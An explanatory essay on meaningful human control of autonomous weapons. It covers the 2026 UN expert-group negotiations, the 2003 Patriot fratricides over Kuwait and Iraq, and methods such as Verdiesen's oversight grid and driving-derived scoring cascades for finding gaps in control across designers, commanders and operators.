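The draft of June 2026 also called for weapons that are sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, terms that were added after December. Mexico welcomed the additions as a foundation for meaningful human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia, India and Israel complained that some of the terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham then offered definitions. Traceability, for example, was defined as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability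 is unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. None of the four terms appears in the final report.

Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a press account, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the last 15 hours of the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites the Washington Post as reporting that they also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by artificial intelligence. The December draft did not explicitly contain such a requirement. Its closest provision concerned legal assessment by a human, and a commander might satisfy it without seeing any individual target. Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but considers the result a sufficient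 basis for negotiations.

Other states had tried to prevent this. On 3 September, Switzerland called the Chair's revised text the minimum it needed and warned that weakening it further could endanger the whole package. Brazil called further weakening "untenable". Both still let the report pass the next day because, under the consensus rule, blocking it would have meant having no report.

### Control, and human judgement

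Delegations also disagreed over word order. The December draft had "human judgement and control", and the final report has "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan were among those who preferred the older order, because in the newer one "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", so a machine might supply the control and a human only the judgement. Greece also preferred the older order but accepted the change because it thought the text was clear that humans exercise the control (United Nations transcript).

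The difference could matter considerably for distributed control. Suppose a human judges in advance that destroying radars in the square is lawful, and the munition's software then starts, directs and ends each attack. This arrangement might be acceptable if control can come from a machine. But if Greece is right, a person must still be able to act on the judgement, though perhaps only by setting limits before launch.

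Türkiye put its own reading on record a few hours before the adoption. In its view:

- references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law
- provisions with the word "must" reflect obligations that a state already has, and bind it only to that extent
- the provision on mission parameters leaves a weapon free to act autonomously within parameters that a human has authorised, including for navigation and self-protection
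- the whole text should not become a step towards a binding treaty

The third point is puzzling because Hankyoreh 21 lists the provision on mission parameters among those missing from the published report. Either delegates removed it in the last few hours, or part of it survives in another form.

Türkiye's reading shows how little a state might have to change, though it is not binding on anyone else. Russia took a similar position at a preparatory meeting the following week. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, its delegate called human control important for compliance with the law and said that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control, and regretted that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

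By then, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority but not a consensus. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the Review Conference in November, and the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

### Which measures a state may exchange for others

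A state can make up for weak control at the time of attack with stronger earlier measures if the rule sets only a combined total for all contributions. If the rule instead sets a separate minimum for each contribution, no amount of testing makes up for a missing legal assessment. The December draft contained elements of both approaches.

The draft explicitly allowed an army to build the loitering munition without an abort link if the munition destroyed itself after, say, five minutes, since it asked for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. Other exchanges were possible because the draft said only that states "should" take the listed measures, and because "inter alia" left room for measures not on the list. For example, an army that kept the munition to one square kilometre of desert could argue that it needed less supervision. Even the closing provision required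 states only to take the measures "into account" in design and use, not to adopt every one.

But if the army sent the munition over a town and could not anticipate which vehicles it would strike, testing, training and legal advice would not have made the attack permissible under the December draft. The draft prohibited using a weapon when people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. This was the closest the draft came to requiring a minimum level of understanding. It did not require a decision near the time of attack, since a commander can sometimes anticipate the effects over the next hour well, but it would have ruled out some attacks where only a person involved at the time could supply the missing knowledge.

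Without that ban, the settled requirements are lawful use, control and human judgement in some form, and the legal reviews that states already owe. None of them specifies who has to exercise the judgement or how close to the attack. A state that fields the munition without an abort link can cite the report to argue that its tests, its limits and the decision to launch together meet the requirement for control and human judgement. Another state that adopted the same report can cite it to reply that nobody judged the strike that killed the farmer.

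## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot shootdowns are a real case in which one can check whether tests, limits and a decision to launch were together enough for meaningful control. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. Designers, testers, planners, technicians, commanders and crews had all helped determine what the system would fire at, and several inquiries later examined what they had done.

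A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Software classifies whatever the radar tracks and shows it to the crew as a symbol. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so it fits the definition of an autonomous weapon even though a crew is watching.

### One minute over Kuwait

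The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, the missile struck at 23:48 (02:48 local time on 23 March). The aircraft had just begun descending from about 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

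The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. The crew had about one minute to decide, and when no answer came, they fired.

The US investigation attributed the misidentification to a failure of the aircraft's IFF, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed this failure as one of eight contributory factors. The table sets out the main contributions and adds the prewar tests. The last column is inferred from the findings, since the board did not list assumptions.

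| Contribution | Purpose | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | To recognise any anti-radiation missile | Friendly aircraft answering the IFF signal |
| Tests and exercises | To find weaknesses before a war | Somebody fixing them |
| IFF equipment | To let friendly aircraft identify themselves | Ground checks or a cockpit warning revealing any fault |
| Links to other units | To tell the crew what else was flying | The equipment arriving in time |
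| Rules of engagement | To let the battery defend itself | The software classifying tracks correctly |
| Crew training | To make the crew fire in time | The software being right |
| Return routes | To bring aircraft home in a predictable way | Planners knowing where the batteries were |
| The crew's decision | To catch a false alarm | Information that the software had not already used |

The designers had made the criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent matched them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

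The weakness of IFF was already known. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted mode of IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Its task force was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* that some of the kinds of incident seen in 2003 had also occurred in operational tests of the Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War.

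The Tornado's ground crew had checked its encrypted IFF before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. A British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a type of power failure that might not show up in the cockpit. There was a procedure for aircraft without IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew theirs had failed.

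The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted code common to all coalition aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board concluded that their absence made the accident more likely, although the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled that mode too.

The battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The British report calls this "autonomous" operation, referring to the battery's isolation rather than its software. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

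The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### Whether the failures shared a cause

Some of the controls failed from a common cause. The software classified an object as hostile partly because it gave no IFF reply, so when the crew's own equipment received no reply, this added little to what the symbol already reflected. One fault in the aircraft therefore defeated both the software's classification and the crew's check on it. The missing communications suite deprived the crew of the wider picture, and the board believed it might also have made the unencrypted codes harder to obtain.

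Other failures came from a shared expectation of heavy missile attack, which suits broad criteria, largely automatic operation and crews who trust the software. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where tracks are much less ambiguous. But the Defense Science Board points out that in the 30 days of the Iraq campaign, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

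Hypothetical error rates show why this matters. Suppose the software recognises all nine missiles but mistakes one friendly sortie in 4,000 for a missile. It then produces about ten false alarms, so more than half of its missile symbols are wrong. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead, about 99 percent of the symbols would have been right. Whether trusting the software is sensible or reckless therefore depends on how many missiles the enemy fires, even if the error rates stay the same.

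The power fault in the Tornado and the late shipment to the battery, however, were unrelated, so the accident required some bad luck as well as safeguards that depended on one another.

### The safeguard that fired

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before the system engaged anything. Hawley explains that units left the Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready. In his account of 2 April, this is what went wrong:

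1. Electromagnetic interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot, so the first available launcher fired.
4. There was no missile to hit. The interceptor's own seeker looked for one and found the F/A-18.

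The aircraft was near Karbala, on its way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which relays the official summary, gives a different version. Two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Their matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the summary did not say how.

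Hawley's version explains how operators could see a fast ballistic missile where there was only an aircraft, which the official summary left open. But he was writing fourteen years later, and the two versions disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. If the official version is right, three stations confirmed one another's mistake. Their agreement meant little if they were all prone to the same error.

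### Limits, understanding and responsibility

Over Kuwait, people kept to the limits set for them, but those limits did not add up to meaningful control. The Patriot crew fired at a track that met the criteria, as their rules allowed, and the Tornado flew at the published speed and height. An aircraft could obey all the rules for returning home and still qualify as a target. The people who wrote the return procedures had not taken account of the batteries' positions and the likely arcs of their missiles. A different route or tighter criteria might have removed the overlap. An air headquarters in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace, while a separate land headquarters in Kuwait held operational command of the Patriots. Liaison staff linked the two headquarters, which could have compared their plans but did not.

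Much of what the crew needed to know was known, but by different people. The designers knew how broad the criteria were, people who had run exercises knew that IFF often failed, and air planners knew that friendly aircraft would be descending towards Ali Al Salem. Anyone who put these facts together would have seen that a track on that path could easily be a friendly aircraft even if it didn't respond to IFF. On 2 April, if Hawley is right, a reminder from a battery that it was in automatic mode might have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

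But nobody knew that this Tornado's IFF was not working, so pooling knowledge would not have revealed the fault. Somebody had to send the aircraft an IFF query in flight and notice that no reply came. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended such a check after every take-off.

In 1992 Hawley urged caution about automatic mode in an unpublished paper, but he did not persuade the Army. By his account, an officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

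Responsibility is harder to assess, because the inquiries mostly looked for causes. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed their rules, and the Tornado's crew made their checks. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. This may not be a problem of many hands, although it looks like one. Some officials presumably knew from the exercises that friendly aircraft often failed to answer, and still let the Patriot treat silence as a sign of a missile. If that was an unreasonable risk, they were responsible for taking it. But their responsibility would not have given anyone control of the missile that hit the Tornado.

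### Bode and Watts on the shrinking role of operators

The Patriot crews' position may be typical of air defence. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, using manufacturers' and governments' publications, think-tank reports, the press and existing databases. They described each system's automated functions and how upgrades had changed them. Where they could, they also recorded how quickly the system can fire after detecting a target and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much is left for a human to decide.

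They combined this with case studies of the Patriot and three other systems that had hit the wrong aircraft. The other three shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

Bode and Watts found that operators had gradually moved from active control to passive supervision, and now have "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators have little to do most of the time, but may have to recognise a rare mistake within seconds, in a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. Several short-range systems reportedly need only about six seconds from detection to firing. Bode and Watts conclude that human control of some targeting decisions has become meaningless, and that states have come to treat this as normal without openly deciding to.

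The evidence is limited because much about these systems is secret, including the rules under which crews use them. The authors call their entries indicative rather than definite. Case studies of accidents also show how supervision fails but not how often. In the same war, Patriots stopped at least eight of the nine ballistic missiles they engaged, and probably the ninth.

Telling operators to be more suspicious would not solve the problem either. The crew of the USS Vincennes, which shot down the Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board, disregarded correct information from their instruments.

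Bode and Watts also argue that control at the point of use is more decisive than control during research and development. The Tornado case only partly supports this. The Patriot crew might have saved the aircraft by waiting, but did not know that waiting would help. Other people had to provide the codes, the communications and tighter criteria beforehand.

### Whether better design and training would have been enough

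*Machine Failing* (2024) examines the Patriot shootdowns and three other cases, and argues that procurement officials and contractors developed the software in a way that set its users up to fail. For the Patriot, the Army's users and the software contractors were badly out of touch with each other. If that was the main problem, better design and training might have been enough to prevent the shootdowns, which would make them weaker evidence that people cannot supervise such systems.

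This is quite convincing for the Tornado, since tighter criteria, a cockpit warning or practice with false alarms might each have prevented the accident. It is less convincing as a general solution. Bode and Watts note that software with very precise criteria can miss a real missile that flies a little differently than expected, and they warn that training is "not a panacea". The standby setting was itself meant as an improvement, and it failed within days.

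Hawley takes a middle position. He blames the Army for shortening training after 1991 and for drilling crews by rote. He thinks prudent use is possible if expert crews learn when to distrust the system and developers can still redesign it after trials. But he doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a complex automated system, and he quotes the general who asked for the Army laboratory's review as describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

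After the second shootdown, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every engagement. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to request it. In Hawley's view, the restrictions took the Patriot out of combat. Patriots fired no more missiles in that campaign, though Iraq also launched no more missiles for them to intercept. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

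The Army added oversight to its own chain of command. It also began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications, and it trained them on incidents like those of 2003. But it barely lengthened the training, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Britain began modifying the Tornado so that the cockpit would warn of every kind of IFF failure.

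The problem persisted after 2003. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby American carrier. According to Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, the Navy's investigation found a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

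## How gaps between contributions are found

Inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which killed three aircrew, identified many gaps in control of the system. Some of these gaps had existed for years and could have been found earlier. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have proposed several methods for finding such gaps before they cause harm, though some of the methods were developed for cars.

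### Five kinds of gap

The loitering munition can illustrate the main kinds:

- A task that nobody holds: Someone has to check after each software update that the munition's self-destruct timer still works. The manufacturer thinks this is part of the army's acceptance checks, and the army thinks the manufacturer does it.
- An assumption that nobody hands over: All the engineer's training photographs show vehicles from above 500 metres. The commander doesn't know this and sends the munition out under low cloud, at 200 metres.
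- A stale test result: The test team measured the error rate on dry grassland. Then it snows, or the contractor replaces the software, and the figure in the commander's briefing no longer describes the weapon in use.
- Understanding without answerability, or the reverse: The programmers and the commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's case each had only one of the two.
- A right to abort that comes too late: The munition strikes 12 seconds after it selects a vehicle. The video takes 4 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 6 seconds to recognise a civilian truck, and the abort signal takes another 3. The operator is one second too late.

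Similar gaps occur in practice. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* reports a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners about the assistance systems in modern cars. The examiners thought that nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure drivers understood these systems.

People can also misunderstand an assumption that they have been told. Verdiesen, whose 2024 doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology is on human oversight of autonomous weapons, asked a panel of experts about an imaginary weapon that attacks people it has identified with 99 percent confidence. Military panelists thought this figure made the weapon more reliable, but a computer vision specialist thought it was too uncertain. If the figure is accurate, a weapon that identifies 300 people gets about three of them wrong. The panel had only 14 members, but the disagreement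 shows how a commander could be reassured by a figure that an engineer meant as a warning.

### A grid of layers and periods

Together with Santoni de Sio and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, Verdiesen developed the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework. They thought that most accounts of meaningful human control concentrated on one operator and one weapon, and neglected the institutions around them. Their framework has three layers:

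- the technical layer, which contains the weapon and its software
- the socio-technical layer, in which people work with the weapon
- the governance layer, in which institutions supervise those people

Each layer is divided into the periods before, during and after the weapon's deployment, which gives a grid of nine cells. An analyst lists the control mechanisms in each cell, looks for empty cells, and then checks whether each mechanism receives the information it needs from the others. For example, a unit can explain an attack afterwards only if it can retrieve and understand a record of what the weapon did.

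When the three researchers filled in the grid from the academic literature, one cell remained empty because they found no mechanism by which an institution oversees a system while it is in use. They then filled in the grid with the controls the Dutch armed forces apply to weapons in general.

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
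| **Socio-technical** | Rules of engagement, chain of command, area of responsibility | Forward air controller, who directs the release of weapons | Report on each use of a weapon, which public prosecutors receive through the military police |
| **Technical** | Setting for the level of control over the weapon | Guidance for some missiles, but nothing for most weapons after launch | Assessment of the damage |

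Every cell now had an entry, but some entries were weak. The mandate contains nothing specific about the use of weapons. No independent institution monitors the targeting process. Lessons from an evaluation often fail to reach the next mandate, perhaps because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while a national government writes the evaluation. Lessons are fed back more often in the two lower layers, where the armed forces can change the rules themselves.

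For a fully autonomous weapon, the researchers found two gaps, both during deployment. In the socio-technical layer, nobody controls the specific actions the weapon takes to pursue its goal. In the governance layer, no independent institution monitors those actions.

The first gap follows largely from Verdiesen's definition of an autonomous weapon. Under that definition, which comes from two Dutch advisory bodies, humans cannot stop the weapon's attack once it has begun. A munition with a working abort link would at least partly fill that gap.

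The second gap exists only if the governance cell must be filled by a process independent of the military, a requirement that was not part of the Dutch grid. The targeting process filled that cell for ordinary weapons, and armed forces would still use it for autonomous ones. Someone who agrees with Ekelhof that control lies in the targeting process could therefore see no gap in that cell. So the grid helps people find where control is missing only after they have decided what counts as control.

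### The grid for the munition

Suppose an army has made the following arrangements for the loitering munition.

| | Before the attack | During the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | The legal reviewer approves the munition for use against mobile radars in open country | Empty | The ministry investigates if anyone reports civilian deaths |
| **Socio-technical** | The commander reads the test report and chooses the square and the hour | The operator watches the video and can abort | The unit reports what it destroyed |
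| **Technical** | The team tests version 1 of the software, and the contractor later installs version 2 | The software selects a vehicle, and the abort link stays open | Empty |

The two empty cells are easy to notice. An officer at headquarters with the authority to ground all the munitions after a first mistake would be enough to fill the one in the governance layer, and could prevent the same fault from killing people elsewhere. An inspector on every flight would be impractical and isn't needed.

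The technical cell is empty because a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, along with any onboard record of why its software selected that vehicle. The army could fill the cell only if the munition transmitted its images and classifications before impact.

Other problems are in cells that look full:

- The commander's test report describes version 1, but the munition runs version 2.
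- The legal reviewer approved the munition for open country, but the commander's square includes the edge of a town.
- The operator can abort, but with the delays described earlier, the signal arrives a second after the strike.
- The unit has only the software's label to go by, so it reports a destroyed radar even if the munition hit a meteorologist's truck. The ministry then has no reason to investigate.

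The last problem is particularly bad, because the fault that caused the death also hides it.

An analyst has to compare cells to find most of these problems. Nine cells make 36 pairs, of which only 12 are adjacent on the grid. The legal approval and the software update are not adjacent, for example, although the update may mean that the weapon in use is no longer the one the reviewer approved. The grid is good at revealing tasks that nobody holds. It can also help reveal stale results and lost assumptions if people enter details such as version numbers and permitted terrain, but an entry that reads "testing completed" would hide them.

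### Whether the contributions fit together

Comparing how planners and designers describe the same weapon can reveal mismatches. Verdiesen discusses a proposal by Umbrello that combines two levels of analysis. The operational level covers planning, the choice of targets and other decisions that military staff make before an attack, much as Ekelhof describes them. The design level covers whose reasons the weapon responds to and who understands it, as in the tracking and tracing conditions.

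Umbrello argues that meaningful human control requires both levels and that each has to inform the other. Planners should tell designers what missions they have in mind, and designers should tell planners what the weapon can do. For the munition, the planners' description would include a flight at 200 metres over the edge of a town, and the designers' would include software trained on photographs taken above 500 metres. Anyone who read both descriptions could see that the munition would fly lower than the heights its software was trained on.

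But the comparison works only if both facts are in the descriptions, and the engineer may never have noticed that all the photographs came from high altitude. Umbrello also accepts that weapons on the ground are harder to deal with, because they often meet changing situations that planning has not settled. Verdiesen objects that the proposal leaves out the governance layer, so it would not reveal that the ministry has no way of learning about mistakes.

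Structured hazard analysis gives people a more definite procedure:

1. List everything that each person and component has to do.
2. For each item, ask what would happen if they did not do it, did it wrongly or did it too late.
3. Where the result would be dangerous, find out who could prevent it and whether they would have the time and information.

If the list includes "the operator aborts a mistaken strike", asking whether the abort could come too late reveals the missing second. The method would also expose the gap in checking the self-destruct timer, because no name would appear next to that task. It works less well when two harmless-looking facts are dangerous only in combination, as in harvest week. If 20 items can each go wrong in three ways, analysts have to consider 60 single failures, but 1,710 pairs of failures in different items.

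Monkhouse encountered a similar difficulty in a doctoral thesis that proposes a method of hazard analysis for cars that humans and machines control together. A workshop for the thesis found that safety analyses become larger and more complex when control is shared, and that engineers then have to reconsider what it means for a driver to be able to control a hazard.

### What each person can do

The methods so far look for missing or mismatched contributions. Others look at whether the contributors themselves are in a position to exercise control. In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that designers can check:

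1. People have explicitly defined where the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the system stays within those limits.
2. The humans and the machine have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
3. The people who have responsibility also have the authority and the ability to control the system.
4. People can link the system's actions to decisions by humans who were aware of their moral responsibility.

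The first property would require someone to write down that the munition must not search near towns, even though it is technically able to. The second is missing if a commander believes the operator is watching live video when the picture is several seconds old. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention a car whose driver believes the car is in control, while the car's software treats the driver as in control.

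The third property is the most useful for finding gaps, because it amounts to two comparisons that one can make for each person:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

The operator has the authority to abort but not the ability, because the signal arrives too late, so the first comparison fails. Suppose the army would blame the test director for any undetected weakness, but the contractor can deliver the munition before the tests are complete. The second comparison then fails, because the test director has responsibility without the authority to delay delivery. The operator needs more time and the test director needs the power to refuse delivery, neither of which a larger abort button or a stricter job description would provide.

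Under the fourth property, anyone who makes a decision with moral implications should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine later carries it out. People should also be able to start from any outcome and readily identify the decisions that led to it. Developers and users therefore have to record their decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but think it necessary for checking whether that condition is met.

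An army could test the backward link by picking a past strike and trying to trace it back to a choice of training images, a test result and an order. But a record of decisions covers only the decisions people made. If no one thought of weather radars, they won't appear in the record, and an investigator may read a complete file without finding out what went wrong.

### Scoring the contributors

A method from traffic engineering replaces such yes-or-no checks with scores. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, introduced a "cascade" for judging how far an automated car satisfies the tracing condition. As *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes it, an evaluator proceeds as follows:

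1. Identify everyone who might have control of the system.
2. Score each person on a six-point scale for four things: how much operational control they exert, how involved they are, how well they can understand and use the system, and how well they can understand their moral responsibility for it.
3. For each of the four, keep the highest score that anybody received.
4. Go through the four in order and carry the lowest score forward, so that a weakness at an early stage limits everything after it. The last result is the score for tracing.

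Here are some invented scores for the munition, from 1 (none) to 6 (full).

| | Operational control | Involvement | Understands the munition | Understands their responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Commander | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Operator | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Highest score | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lowest so far | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The munition gets 5 out of 6, which looks reassuring. But the highest score for understanding comes from the engineer and the highest score for responsibility from the commander. The original tracing condition requires one person with both, and nobody here comes close. To measure that, the evaluator should first take the lower of each person's last two scores and only then look for the best person:

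max(min(6, 2), min(2, 6), min(2, 4)) = 2.

So the cascade misses the gap that the tracing condition was meant to expose. Adding people can also never lower the score, since a new person either raises one of the highest scores or leaves them all unchanged. Someone who thinks a team can satisfy the tracing condition together may prefer the higher figure, but that figure is justified only if the engineer and the commander share what they know, which the cascade does not score.

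Taking the lower score first would correct this fault, but the results would still depend on who does the scoring. Commanders who overestimate a weapon will probably overestimate their own understanding of it too, so someone else should assess them. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists ways in which ignorance undermines control, and the assessor could look for these. They include poor training, not knowing how the system makes decisions and misjudging its capabilities.

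### Looking again after the weapon enters service

Legal review, which states already use for weapons, is another way to find gaps. Reviewers must combine information about a weapon's design, tests and intended use, and may attach conditions to their approval. Verdiesen cites a 2017 survey that found review procedures in at least nine countries, including the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, but no standard way of carrying them out.

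States mostly conduct these reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a weapon, so a review can miss anything that changes later. Verdiesen thinks autonomous weapons need more frequent reviews, whereas the UN experts dropped a provision on reviewing significant modifications from their final report of September 2026. More frequent reviews may still be too slow. If a review takes three months and the contractor updates the software every two weeks, the munition's software will be about six versions ahead of the reviewed one when the review ends. The army could use only reviewed versions, but it would then be flying munitions with faults the contractor had already corrected. A short check for minor updates and a full review for major ones would be a sensible compromise, provided someone other than the contractor decides which updates are minor.

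Another approach is to compare what the weapon does with what people wanted it to do. Verdiesen adapts the Glass Box method, in which people translate values into norms, and norms into observable requirements. They then check whether the system and its operators meet those requirements. They do not need to inspect the software, which manufacturers often keep secret.

Verdiesen illustrates this with an imaginary weapon that protects soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives. It may attack people only if it has identified them as members of an enemy group with 99 percent confidence. It finds three people behind a rock and attacks. A review afterwards discovers that the confidence was 100 percent for two of them but only 97 percent for the third. The software had applied the threshold to the average:

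(100 + 100 + 97) / 3 = 99.

The people who set the threshold had meant it to apply to each person in a group, but whoever wrote the technical requirement had not understood this. The error grows with the size of the group. In a group of ten, the software could attack someone it had identified with only 90 percent confidence if it was certain about the other nine. In Verdiesen's example, the finding leads to a software change and a new legal review before anyone uses the weapon again.

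The example shows that a gap may come to light only after an attack. The engineers could have found the error earlier by trying a few made-up groups and asking the commanders whether the weapon should fire. The review found from outside that one person was below the threshold, but an independent committee had to examine the technical requirements to learn why. Without access to those requirements, nobody could have been sure that the next version was any better.

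Verdiesen simulated the procedures for a surveillance drone's flight to show that the approach can work. Before the flight, the simulated process checks the weather and whether a map is available. It also checks that the boundaries of the area of operation, a restricted zone and an electronic warfare threat are known. If anything is missing, the process goes back to obtain it. After the flight, people compare the drone's route with these boundaries and record any violation in a report.

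Verdiesen assumed that nobody could communicate with the drone, so the simulation does not monitor its flight. This leaves open the gap that the oversight framework had identified, the lack of oversight during deployment. The drone was also unarmed, partly because some of the researchers were uncomfortable working on a weapon.

### Whether a full grid proves control

So far there is little evidence that these methods find gaps in real weapons. Verdiesen discussed the oversight framework with experts but did not have time to validate it rigorously. She applied it to only one kind of weapon, in the air and at the tactical level. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed their four properties by brainstorming across disciplines, and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software. The cascade and Monkhouse's method also come from work on cars. Calvert (2025) writes in *Principles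 and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that progress on putting the concept into practice has stalled in defence, where it originated, while research on automated driving has advanced.

Methods that work for cars may not work for weapons. Engineers can collect data from millions of ordinary journeys, and other drivers do not usually try to deceive the car. But wars are rare, much of what happens in them is secret, and enemies adapt.

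Researchers could still test the methods on past accidents. They could give several teams only the information available before the Patriot shootdowns, ask some of the teams to use the grid, and see whether those teams found more of the gaps than the others. The teams would have to be unfamiliar with the case. They should also examine systems that worked well, to show how often a method raises false alarms.

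The results of even a reliable method depend on what people enter into it. Every cell of the Dutch grid was filled, although the lessons of one mission often failed to reach the next mandate. An army that wants to look responsible can fill all nine cells with documents that nobody reads. Verdiesen cites a useful standard from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who holds that seeing to it that something happens takes more than the thing happening. The responsible person has to make sure that a process exists, check from time to time that it still works, and change it if it doesn't.

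By this standard, the entry "the operator can abort" should include the date of the last exercise in which an operator aborted in time. An army can also plant a harmless fault, such as a briefing based on tests of an outdated software version, and see whether anyone stops the launch. This is much better evidence than a signature, though it tests only how people handle the kinds of fault the organisers thought of.

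A full grid is therefore weak evidence of control, because it is easy to fill every cell without having control. An empty cell is stronger evidence of a problem, but not conclusive, since a mechanism elsewhere may compensate for it. For example, the operator's inability to abort in time matters less if the commander picks a square that is certain to stay empty of civilians for the whole hour.

### Who can see the whole grid

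Someone has to fill in the grid and compare its cells, but each organisation usually has the information for only some of them. The contractor knows the software and may regard its test data as a commercial secret. The commander knows the missions, and legal reviewers see the weapon before it enters service. In the Netherlands, prosecutors receive a report on each use of a weapon and parliament receives an evaluation of the whole mission, but neither necessarily learns how the software performed in tests.

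Verdiesen wants the committees that provide feedback to include people from outside government, such as representatives of industry, campaign groups and citizens' organisations. Outsiders would be less inclined to protect the armed forces and might ask questions that officials no longer think of. But without security clearance they could not see most of the test data or attack plans, and people who have clearance often work for the organisations they would have to criticise.

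A small permanent office within the defence ministry might be the best available compromise, if it were separate from the officials who buy weapons and the commanders who use them. The ministry could make access to test data a condition of every purchase, and the office would need the power to suspend a weapon's use. The office could publish how many gaps it found and how long they remained open, without revealing what they were. Contractors might still record as little as possible, so the contracts would have to specify which tests and changes to document.

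Such an office could find many gaps without seeing the most closely guarded secrets. It could discover most of the mismatches in the munition's grid from just the version numbers, the conditions attached to the legal approval, the boundaries of the square and the delays in the abort link. The engineer's assumption about altitude is harder to find, because someone would have to look through the training photographs and notice that none was taken from below 500 metres.
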